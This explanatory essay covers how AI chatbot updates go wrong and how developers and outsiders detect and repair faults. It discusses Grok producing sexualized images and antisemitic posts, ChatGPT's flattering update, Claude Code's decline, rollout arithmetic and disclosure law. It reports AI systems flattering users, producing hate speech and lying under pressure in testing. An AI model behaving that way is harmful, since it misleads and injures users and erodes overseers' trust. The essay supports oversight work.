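On 3 January, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted a post from Grok's account about "lapses in safeguards" that "we" were "urgently fixing". A chatbot's post is weak evidence of what its developer knew, but news organisations were covering the problem by then. X first limited image generation five days later, on 8 January. At the hourly rate in Bloomberg's report, those five days would add about 800,000 images.

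The first limit was also narrow, since paying subscribers could still generate and edit images (Nolan, 2026). X tightened the rules on 14 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, but Conger and colleagues found that users could still make sexual content in private on Grok's app and website.

This episode combined the two problems, since many people wrote the requests, as on a platform, and one system fulfilled them. Grimmelmann's worry about speed applies here, because the number of images rose about fourteenfold. But xAI could have switched off image editing on the first day, and no request, however worded, would then have produced a picture. The delay was in deciding to act, which can be harder when a feature is popular. On 6 January, X's head of product announced record engagement without mentioning the images.

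### Sixteen hours at ten million replies an hour

The damage from a faulty chatbot depends on how quickly people detect the fault and respond. In an invented example, a chatbot sends 10 million replies an hour, and an edit causes a fault in one in every 10,000 replies. That makes 1,000 faulty replies an hour, or 16,000 if the fault lasts 16 hours.

Suppose users report 1% of faulty replies and an alarm goes off after 50 reports. Let k be the number of reports needed, q the share of faults reported, p the fault rate, V the replies per hour, and s the share of users with the new version, assuming that they use the chatbot as much as everyone else. On average:

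faulty replies before the alarm = k / q = 50 / 0.01 = 5,000

hours before the alarm = k / (q × p × V × s) = 5 / s

The first formula does not include the share of users who have the new version, so about 5,000 faulty replies go out before the alarm whether that share is 100% or 1%. The alarm comes after five hours with a full release and after 500 hours, or about three weeks, with a 1% release.

The size of the rollout matters after the alarm. Suppose the developer then needs 11 hours to understand the reports and stop the fault:

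| Users with the new version | Hours to the alarm | Faulty replies before the alarm | Faulty replies in the next 11 hours | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 5,000 | 11,000 | 16,000 |
| 10% | 50 | 5,000 | 1,100 | 6,100 |
| 1% | 500 | 5,000 | 110 | 5,110 |

A small rollout gives the developer time to think, but it doesn't reduce the number of faulty replies needed to trigger this alarm. The developer also has to lower that number. If an audit raised the share of faults detected from 1% to 20%, the alarm would go off after 250 faulty replies, which would take a 1% rollout 25 hours instead of 500.

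### What a soak period can catch

In a staged rollout, the developer usually assigns each user to one version, so that nobody's conversation changes versions halfway through. The developer might release the new version to 1% of users, then 10%, 50% and 100%, letting it run for a while and checking the results before each increase.

In the model, a 48-hour soak at 1% produces 480 faulty replies and about five reports, too few to trigger the alarm, so the developer releases the edit to everyone. The alarm goes off about four and a half hours later, after the same total of 5,000 faulty replies as before, and everyone has the edit during the 11 hours of response. The soak delays the damage by two days but doesn't reduce it. A 48-hour soak at 10% would average 48 reports, so it would miss the fault slightly more than half the time.

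The same soak works well for common faults. With 1% of users, it has at least an even chance of triggering the alarm if the fault occurs in about one in 960 replies or more. A fault like Grok's in May 2025, which affected nearly every thread, would set off the alarm in about three minutes.

A better alarm would take account of how few people have the new version. Suppose the old version drew a similar complaint about one reply in 10 million. The test group receives 4.8 million replies in 48 hours, so the developer would expect about 0.5 complaints without the fault and about 5.3 with it. An alarm set at three complaints would catch the fault about 90% of the time and go off for about 1.3% of harmless edits. But a hundred such alarms would produce an average of 1.3 false alarms per harmless edit, the same problem that arises in a suite with many checks.

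Some faults take time to appear, even with many users. Claude Code's deletion bug appeared only after an hour's pause, and people may regret a chatbot's advice weeks later. A soak that runs from Friday evening to Sunday evening also includes few people at work, so it might miss a fault that affects spreadsheet work. The developer should base the soak's length on how long the slowest plausible fault would take to appear, as well as on the number of replies needed.

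OpenAI began its two days of monitoring after everyone already had the flattering ChatGPT update, so the update had no real soak. Pausing the rollout at a small share of users would have exposed fewer people. But the update had already done well in an A/B test, and a longer soak could easily have produced more good ratings if OpenAI still wasn't measuring flattery.

A fix for a dangerous fault shouldn't be limited to 1% of users for three weeks while everyone else still has the fault. Long trial releases also overlap when a company makes frequent changes, so the developer has to keep the test groups separate or risk blaming the wrong change for a problem.

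### Public bots and private chats

The model above is for private chats, where only the user sees the reply. On X, other people see it too. Suppose 100 people see each public reply and each has a 1% chance of reporting a fault. A faulty reply then produces one report on average, and the alarm goes off after 50 faulty replies instead of 5,000. That takes three minutes at full release, or five hours at a 1% release, so a 48-hour soak would be long enough.

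Bystanders help the developer stop a public bot after fewer bad replies, but they have to see those replies first. The number of people exposed before the alarm is therefore no smaller, since 50 replies with 100 viewers each also make 5,000 viewings. Screenshots then spread the replies beyond the original audience. The bot may also imitate its own bad replies from earlier in the thread, as Grok may have done in July 2025.

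These calculations also assume that somebody with authority to act is reading the reports. An alarm that goes off within three minutes is of little use if that person doesn't see it for eight hours, and xAI noticed Grok's July fault only on the morning after a late-night update.

Outsiders can check Grok's public replies. For *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud collected 20,000 of the bot's images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal attire in 53% of them. Nobody outside xAI could take a similar sample from the Grok app. If a user alters someone's photograph there, that person may never find out unless the user shares the result. Complaints could therefore have fallen much faster than the number of images when X restricted the public bot and left private generation available.

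Private chats also make the clean-up harder. In the model, 16 hours of traffic contain 160 million replies, including 16,000 faulty ones. The grader from the audit example, which catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 0.1% of good replies, would flag 14,400 of the faulty replies and about 160,000 good ones. If the developer sent a correction for every flagged reply, about eleven would go to unaffected conversations for each one that went to an affected conversation. Reviewers could reduce the errors, but that would take time, and a user who has already stopped taking a medicine needs the correction soon.

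### Five ways to stop a fault

The tools below differ in how much the developer needs to know before using them. The times are rough estimates, except for OpenAI's 24 hours.

| Tool | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown: turn the chatbot off | Minutes after the decision | Everyone loses the service |
| Feature switch: disable or limit one function | Minutes, if the switch exists | Users lose that function; the fault continues through routes the switch doesn't cover |
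| Prompt patch: add or change instructions | Minutes to hours | Can change replies on any subject; leaves the underlying fault in place |
| Output filter: block certain replies | Minutes to tighten an existing filter, longer to build one | Blocks some good replies and misses faults it can't recognise |
| Rollback: restore the previous version | Minutes for a line of text; about 24 hours for ChatGPT in April 2025 | Removes improvements too; the old version may not suit other changes made since |

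A shutdown requires the least knowledge of the fault, so it is useful when a fault is severe and nobody understands it. xAI could turn off a bot that commented on X posts without depriving many people of anything essential. Turning off a general chatbot over a fault in one reply out of 10,000 would withhold 9,999 acceptable replies for each bad one. That may still be right if the bad reply could kill someone, but it would be excessive for a fault such as unwanted mentions of goblins.

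If the fault belongs to one function, the developer can switch off that function and keep the rest of the chatbot running. The developer has to build the switch beforehand and list every route to the function, including the app, the website and the connections other companies use. Grok's image restrictions show that a function can remain available when the list is incomplete or when a company deliberately leaves some routes open.

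After the July episode, xAI said it had taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posted on X, which amounts to an output filter. Such a filter can stop a bad reply without changing how the model writes the good ones. But the grader from the clean-up example, used as a filter, would block about 10,000 good replies an hour along with 900 faulty ones. A former OpenAI employee told the Financial Times, whose article The Irish Times carried, that eliminating hate speech completely can mean "sacrificing part of the experience for the user".

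Platforms face the same choice with what Facebook calls "break-glass" measures. Before tense events, Facebook has slowed the spread of posts and enforced its rules more strictly against anything that looked inflammatory. Douek told Hendrix that platforms accept more false positives at such times because they consider the risk high enough. These measures also weaken the claim that a chatbot alone has a central control, although they only reduce the spread of harmful posts.

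Rollback is usually the safest lasting repair for an ordinary update, because the developer already knows how the old version behaves. It can be slow with a large model, and OpenAI's was slow because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. Keeping the old version ready to run during the rollout should make rollback faster, though this requires extra servers. The developer also has to restore the whole combination that worked, since an old model with a new prompt may be untested.

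Someone needs the authority to use each of the five tools without waiting for a meeting. If a fault starts at 11 p.m., for example, the night shift should be able to shut down the bot. Julia Stoyanovich, who directs the Center for Responsible AI at New York University, compares Grok's behaviour with that of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that failed in 2016. In NYU Tandon's *Grok controversies raise questions about moderating, regulating AI content*, she argues that technical safeguards against hate speech need policies and "substantial human intervention and oversight" as well.

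### An emergency prompt patch is another update

OpenAI's late-night prompt edit mitigated much of the harm from the flattering model before the rollback was complete. The edit was probably right, since the alternatives were to leave the model unchanged for another day or turn off ChatGPT. But a patch like this reaches everyone quickly and with less testing than an ordinary edit.

Platformer cites two computer scientists who told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a bot's output extremely quickly, with no regard for the rest of the system, would edit the system prompt. They were explaining Grok's faulty edit of May 2025, but their description also fits a hurried repair.

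Suppose the chatbot has started praising people for quitting their medication, and the developer adds the instruction "challenge the user's health decisions." The chatbot now properly warns people who say they have quit. But when another user says her doctor has told her to stop a drug because of a dangerous side effect, the chatbot urges her to reconsider. The developer wrote the patch to fix the first failure and had no time to think of the opposite case.

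The developer may also not know the cause yet. A patch written before any ablations may contradict a harmful instruction without removing it. The model can then follow the harmful instruction in some conversations and the patch in others.

A quick test of a patch can miss a new fault that is more common than the one being fixed. If the developer checks 300 varied replies and finds no new fault, the patch could still cause faults in about 1% of replies, by the same calculation as for rare faults. At 10 million replies an hour, that would be 100,000 faulty replies an hour, compared with the 1,000 that the patch was meant to stop. Most patches won't be nearly that bad.

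The developer can write and test patches for likely emergencies in advance, such as one that answers all questions about stopping medication with a fixed, cautious reply. For an unexpected fault, the developer can run the most important regression tests, including cases where the new instruction should not apply, and have a colleague read the instruction. A patch for a mild fault can go to a tenth of users for half an hour first, but a patch for a dangerous fault should go to everyone while the tests continue.

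Temporary patches also tend to stay in place. Platformer describes Drew Breunig's review of a 17,000-word system prompt for Claude, in which he found many "hotfixes", short instructions added to correct problems discovered after release. Each may still be useful, but a later model may not need it or may follow it too literally. Grok's July failure came from instructions that xAI had retired but not deleted. An emergency patch should therefore have an owner and an expiry date. After the rollback, the developer should remove the patch, or test it properly with the old version before keeping it.

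## How can outsiders detect a change they were not told about?

A developer knows when it has patched its prompt, but its customers may not. For example, a pharmacy chain might build a chatbot on a language model that it rents from a provider. The chain writes and tests the system prompt, but the provider runs the model, the servers and the safety filters, and can change any of them without asking.

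*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change that materially affects users and that the provider doesn't publicly disclose. This includes an undisclosed switch to a stricter safety filter, even if the model stays the same, but not a new model that the provider announces under a new version name.

### Fixed versions and their retirement

Providers usually offer a model under two kinds of name. An alias, such as "gpt-5", points to whichever version the provider currently recommends. A snapshot name refers to one dated version, and a customer who uses it has "pinned" that version. DeepSeek has offered the alias "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 and has pointed it to several models in turn. A customer using that alias would have received each new model without changing any code.

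Abraham and Bucknall scored nine model providers on what they disclose about changes after release. All nine used some kind of versioned name, but only five documented one that customers can pin, and only two published a central list of the snapshots behind their aliases. They also scored seven hosts, which run other companies' models. The hosts' main weakness was that they did not fully disclose changes such as quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to make it cheaper to run. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so some individual points in the scores are debatable.

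Pinning a model version prevents most surprises, but the customer has to trust that the provider is serving the version named. None of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests is the one described in the safety report. Changes to the servers can also affect a pinned model's replies. Anthropic's server faults in August 2025, for example, made replies worse without any new version of the model.

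Providers also eventually retire old snapshots. The pharmacy chain then has to move to a newer version by the provider's deadline, and may get a year's worth of small changes at once. It should start testing the replacement while the old version is still available, because afterwards it can't run both on the same cases.

### Scheduled tests

The chain can also run its regression suite against the live service every night, which matters most where nobody reads the replies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that people notice a drop in quality when they work with the model directly, but in an automated pipeline it stays hidden until several tasks later.

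A nightly test at the 5% significance level would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the system never changed, so the chain needs a stricter threshold or a second run to confirm each alarm. It also has to pay for hundreds of replies a night.

Outsiders need far fewer requests to detect a change if they can compare log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. Some APIs return them with each reply. In an invented example, the model gives its top token a probability of 0.637 (a logarithm of −0.451), and rounding makes the logarithm vary by about 0.002 across repeated requests to the unchanged model. A small update lowers the probability to 0.630 (−0.462), a shift of 0.011 in the logarithm that is obvious after a few requests. To detect the same update from the chosen tokens alone, a customer would need about 74,000 requests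 before it and as many after it, by the sample-size formula for comparing two pass rates.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that a request with one input token and one output token was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. The input can be an arbitrary token unrelated to the change. According to the paper, earlier methods cost so much that outsiders left most LLM APIs unmonitored. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the same problem for users with no special access and includes trials on live services.

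These methods show that something changed, but not whether it matters. New hardware, for example, may shift the probabilities without altering any advice about pills. The chain could therefore run the cheap probability test every hour and the full suite whenever that test raises an alarm. It could also run the full suite once a week, because a stricter output filter may alter the advice while leaving the probabilities the same.

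Providers' terms of service can also hinder researchers who want to publish such measurements. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine providers either restrict benchmarking or ban some competitive uses in ways that may discourage it.

### ChatGPT between March and June 2023

The best-known outside study of changes in a chatbot dates from the early days of ChatGPT. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT’s Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of two OpenAI models. Some of the differences were huge:

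| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Code that ran exactly as returned | 52.0% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% |
| Opinion questions answered | 97.6% | 23.4% | 94.3% | 96.7% |
| Questions needing several facts, correct | 1.2% | 37.8% | 22.8% | 14.0% |

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) disagreed with the many people who took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. They found no evidence that the model had lost any ability, only that it now responded differently to certain prompts and might need slightly different ones.

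The arithmetic test shows why it is hard for outsiders to tell whether a model has declined. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains that the first version of the study used only prime numbers. The March model nearly always answered "prime" and the June model nearly always answered "composite", so the June model seemed much worse. When Narayanan and Kapoor tested 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared.

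Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites of their own, which gave the figures in the table. GPT-4's accuracy on primes fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while its accuracy on composites rose from 70.4% to 99.8%. The March model was therefore doing more than always guessing "prime", though perhaps not much more. About two-thirds of the composites in the range they sampled end in an even digit or a 5, so checking only the last digit would have produced a similar score. However, Chen and colleagues read eight of the March model's worked answers and found the reasoning mostly sound. The June model had largely stopped showing any reasoning, even when the prompt asked for it, and GPT-4's average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

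A simpler explanation for the fall in working code, measured on 50 problems, is that the June model often added explanatory text or the punctuation that marks a code block on a web page, and a computer can't run either. SiliconANGLE (2023) reports that Narayanan and the programmer Simon Willison both objected to the measure.

This criticism is largely right on the question of whether GPT-4 had become less capable. But the change was still a regression for a business whose software passes replies straight to another program, because that program stopped working. The repair depends on the cause, since the business can strip stray punctuation with a line of code but may have to change models if the model has lost ability.

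### Behaviour contracts and release gates

A business that detects a change still has to decide what to do about it. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose that it settle this in advance, in three parts:

- A production contract states what the model must do, with measurable limits.
- A regression suite groups the test cases by the kind of damage a failure would cause, and scores each group separately.
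- A compatibility gate compares each score with the contract and triggers a review if any limit is broken.

In their example, a programming assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code, always return correctly formatted data and have no security violations. The pharmacy chain might require every reply about stopping a prescribed drug to recommend talking to a doctor or pharmacist first.

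Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models, running each of 25 programming prompts by hand three to five times. Code for databases and logins was fairly stable from one model to the next, but formatted data was not. For example, Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra information, and Sonnet 4 once wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. An average over all the prompts could have hidden this pattern.

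They also report a possible silent update. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. This is weak evidence, because repeated runs of the same prompt sometimes gave both passes and failures. They used Claude's website, which doesn't let users pin a version or fix the settings. Most of their comparisons were between models with different names and mainly show what a planned switch can break. Their paper describes the fall in GPT-4's working code as drift "without any version change", but Chen and colleagues had compared two dated versions.

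Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their limits by intuition and don't know how many runs are enough. Strict limits can easily reject acceptable models. If a model formats 99.5% of its replies correctly, a gate that requires 125 correct replies out of 125 will reject it almost half the time.

A gate also can't hold back an update that the provider has made. With a pinned version, the chain can test the next version and delay adopting it for a while. With an alias, the new model is already serving customers when the test fails, and the chain can only adjust its prompt or switch to a backup, so it needs a backup model that has passed the same suite.

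### An audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

In April 2026, a complaint on GitHub presented weeks of logs as evidence that Claude Code had deteriorated. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identifies the account that posted it as belonging to Stella Laurenzo, who has that job at the chip company AMD. According to the copy published by benvanik (2026), *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, the logs came from the programmer Ben Vanik and Claude wrote the analysis. The analysis covers 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool uses between 30 January and 1 April.

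| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to a file the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool uses | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

These direct counts show that the model increasingly edited code without looking at it first, but the explanation for them is an inference. In early March, Claude Code gradually stopped saving the model's reasoning in the logs, but each record kept a coded signature whose length closely tracked the length of the reasoning. The audit used the signatures to estimate that the typical piece of reasoning had shrunk from 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. It concluded that Anthropic was rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. In an online discussion, Vanik also accused the company of removing the text to hide this.

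The audit has several weaknesses. Its percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period, compared with about 15,000 in the last. The number of files read per edit dropped most sharply, from 21.8 to 6.3, between the first two weeks, which the audit counts as part of the good period. In early March Vanik also went from running one to three sessions at once to five to ten or more, so the work itself had changed. After the reasoning text disappeared, the estimated reasoning was shorter outside working hours than during them, which doesn't fit simple rationing at busy times.

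The reported 80-fold rise in requests to the model between February and March is probably an artefact of the February log, which contains 1,498 requests for 5,608 prompts, although each prompt normally needs at least one.

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied that hiding the reasoning affected only the display. He pointed to two other changes that could have shortened the reasoning itself. On 9 February, Claude Code began letting the new model set the length of its reasoning, and in early March the default effort level dropped to medium.

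Anthropic confirmed in a report later that month that Claude Code had got worse and that the lower effort setting was one of three causes. But the deletion bug began on 26 March, in the last week of the logs, and the word limits came two weeks after the logs ended. None of the three explains the decline in February, so InfoQ overstated the match when it said the symptoms "align closely" with Anthropic's causes.

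Even the effort setting may not explain Vanik's experience. He said he had set effort to the maximum and switched off the feature that let the model choose. If he did so before March, the new default shouldn't have affected him, and the cause of the decline he reported remains unknown.

Repeating a small set of tasks would have given stronger evidence than thousands of ordinary sessions. Vanik could have saved a few dozen finished tasks with their original code and given them to Claude Code again each week with the same settings. Other outside researchers can do something similar with public conversations such as WildChat. Anyone planning an audit should also back up the logs, because Claude Code deletes old ones by default, and Vanik had lost most of January's.

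### Published prompts and release notes

Outsiders would have less to investigate if developers published their changes. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (July 2025) found no published system prompts for the leading models of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. xAI had begun publishing Grok's after the failure that May. Anthropic published Claude's, but without the descriptions of its tools.

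AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* argues that governments should consider requiring companies to publish their prompts, and that a rule in one large market would force companies to be open everywhere. The main danger it describes is an edit subtler than the one behind Grok's conspicuous remarks about South Africa. Grok's February 2025 instruction to ignore criticism of Musk and Trump supports the argument for publication, since users found it by reading the prompt.

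A public prompt can also show how a company repaired a fault. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of why Grok 4, when asked for its surname, searched the web and found a meme calling it "MechaHitler". xAI changed the prompt and posted the details on GitHub.

However, the published text may differ from what the model receives. A prompt is often a template with gaps, such as:

*You are a pharmacy assistant. Today is {date}. Notes about this user: {notes}. {extra_rules}*

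The harness fills the gaps in the published template when a user sends a message. The notes might list a heart condition for one user and be empty for another. The last gap might be empty on Monday and hold three new instructions on Tuesday, although the template hasn't changed. Grok's July 2025 failure was broadly similar, because upstream code added retired instructions to its input. Someone who checked only the published prompt could easily have concluded that nothing had changed.

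Users can sometimes record the actual prompt. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so Vanik could inspect its traffic by placing a program between it and Anthropic's servers. This doesn't work for a chatbot on a website, because the company's servers assemble the prompt where users can't see it.

Even the exact prompt wouldn't reveal a change in code or settings. Claude Code's system prompt could have been identical before and after Anthropic lowered the reasoning effort or introduced the deletion bug.

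Release notes can cover such changes, and some are very detailed. Anthropic's (2026) change log for Claude Code records a change to its guidance on default typefaces. But a developer can list only the effects it knows about. On the day of release, an accurate note about the change that introduced the deletion bug would have described a saving for people returning to old sessions. A dated note would still have helped users connect their complaints with the change.

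### Which laws reach an ordinary update?

In their July 2025 letter to xAI about its testing, senators and House members also asked whether the company had followed a different process for the May and July updates, and whether it planned any version of Grok in which antisemitic remarks would be "a feature rather than a bug" (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025). They gave xAI three weeks to answer, but xAI had no legal obligation to reply. The laws that do impose obligations mostly concern larger events than a bad update.

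| Law | What triggers a duty | Does an ordinary regression qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 34 | A very large platform or search engine plans a function likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks | Usually not |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | An unplanned change affects compliance with the rules, or the system's intended purpose changes | Not for a general chatbot |
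| EU AI Act, serious incidents | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Only if it causes such harm |
| California's frontier AI act | A new or substantially modified frontier model, or a critical safety incident | Rarely |

The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as X, to assess their systemic risks every year and before introducing a function that could critically affect those risks. Image editing in Grok on X looks like such a function. The requirement to assess new functions doesn't appear to cover the accidental restoration of retired instructions, which X couldn't have assessed beforehand because nobody knew about it. The annual assessment should cover how the company controls updates in general, but it may come months after a fault.

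The AI Act's rules on substantial modification cover high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, and do not apply yet. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must separately keep their technical documentation up to date and report serious incidents. A developer may have to report a case in which its chatbot persuades someone to stop taking heart medicine and that person dies, but it probably doesn't have to report that the chatbot flattered 500 million people for five days if nobody can trace a serious injury to the flattery.

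California's threshold is higher still. The act's definition of catastrophic risk, quoted in xAI's safety framework (2025), requires a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing certain serious crimes without human oversight, or evading control. Developers must report some smaller incidents, including an unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury. But the unauthorised edits to Grok changed its prompt, not its weights. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also targets severe harm from the most advanced models.

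Claude Code's forgetfulness, ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's antisemitic output all appear to fall below these laws' incident thresholds, judging by the publicly known harm. Other laws, such as those on consumer protection or hate speech, may still apply.

xAI's framework shows how little a plan written for California's act has to cover. It lists a test for sycophancy but sets no pass mark for it, and it accepts a model that lies in just under half the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. It sets no limit on hate speech. xAI does say that it monitors public comments on X, and it concedes that outside reports are less useful for chatbots because most conversations are private.

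Abraham and Bucknall point out that current rules often refer to "material" or "substantial" changes without clearly stating when a developer must disclose an update or retest the system. They propose three triggers: a change in what the system can do, a measured shift in its behaviour, or a change to an important component. They also want legal protection for researchers who test these services in the public interest. The component trigger would be the easiest to apply, because the developer knows when it has edited a prompt or replaced a filter. A behavioural trigger could cover faults whose effects the developer doesn't foresee, like the deletion bug, but regulators would have to specify the test and how large a shift counts.
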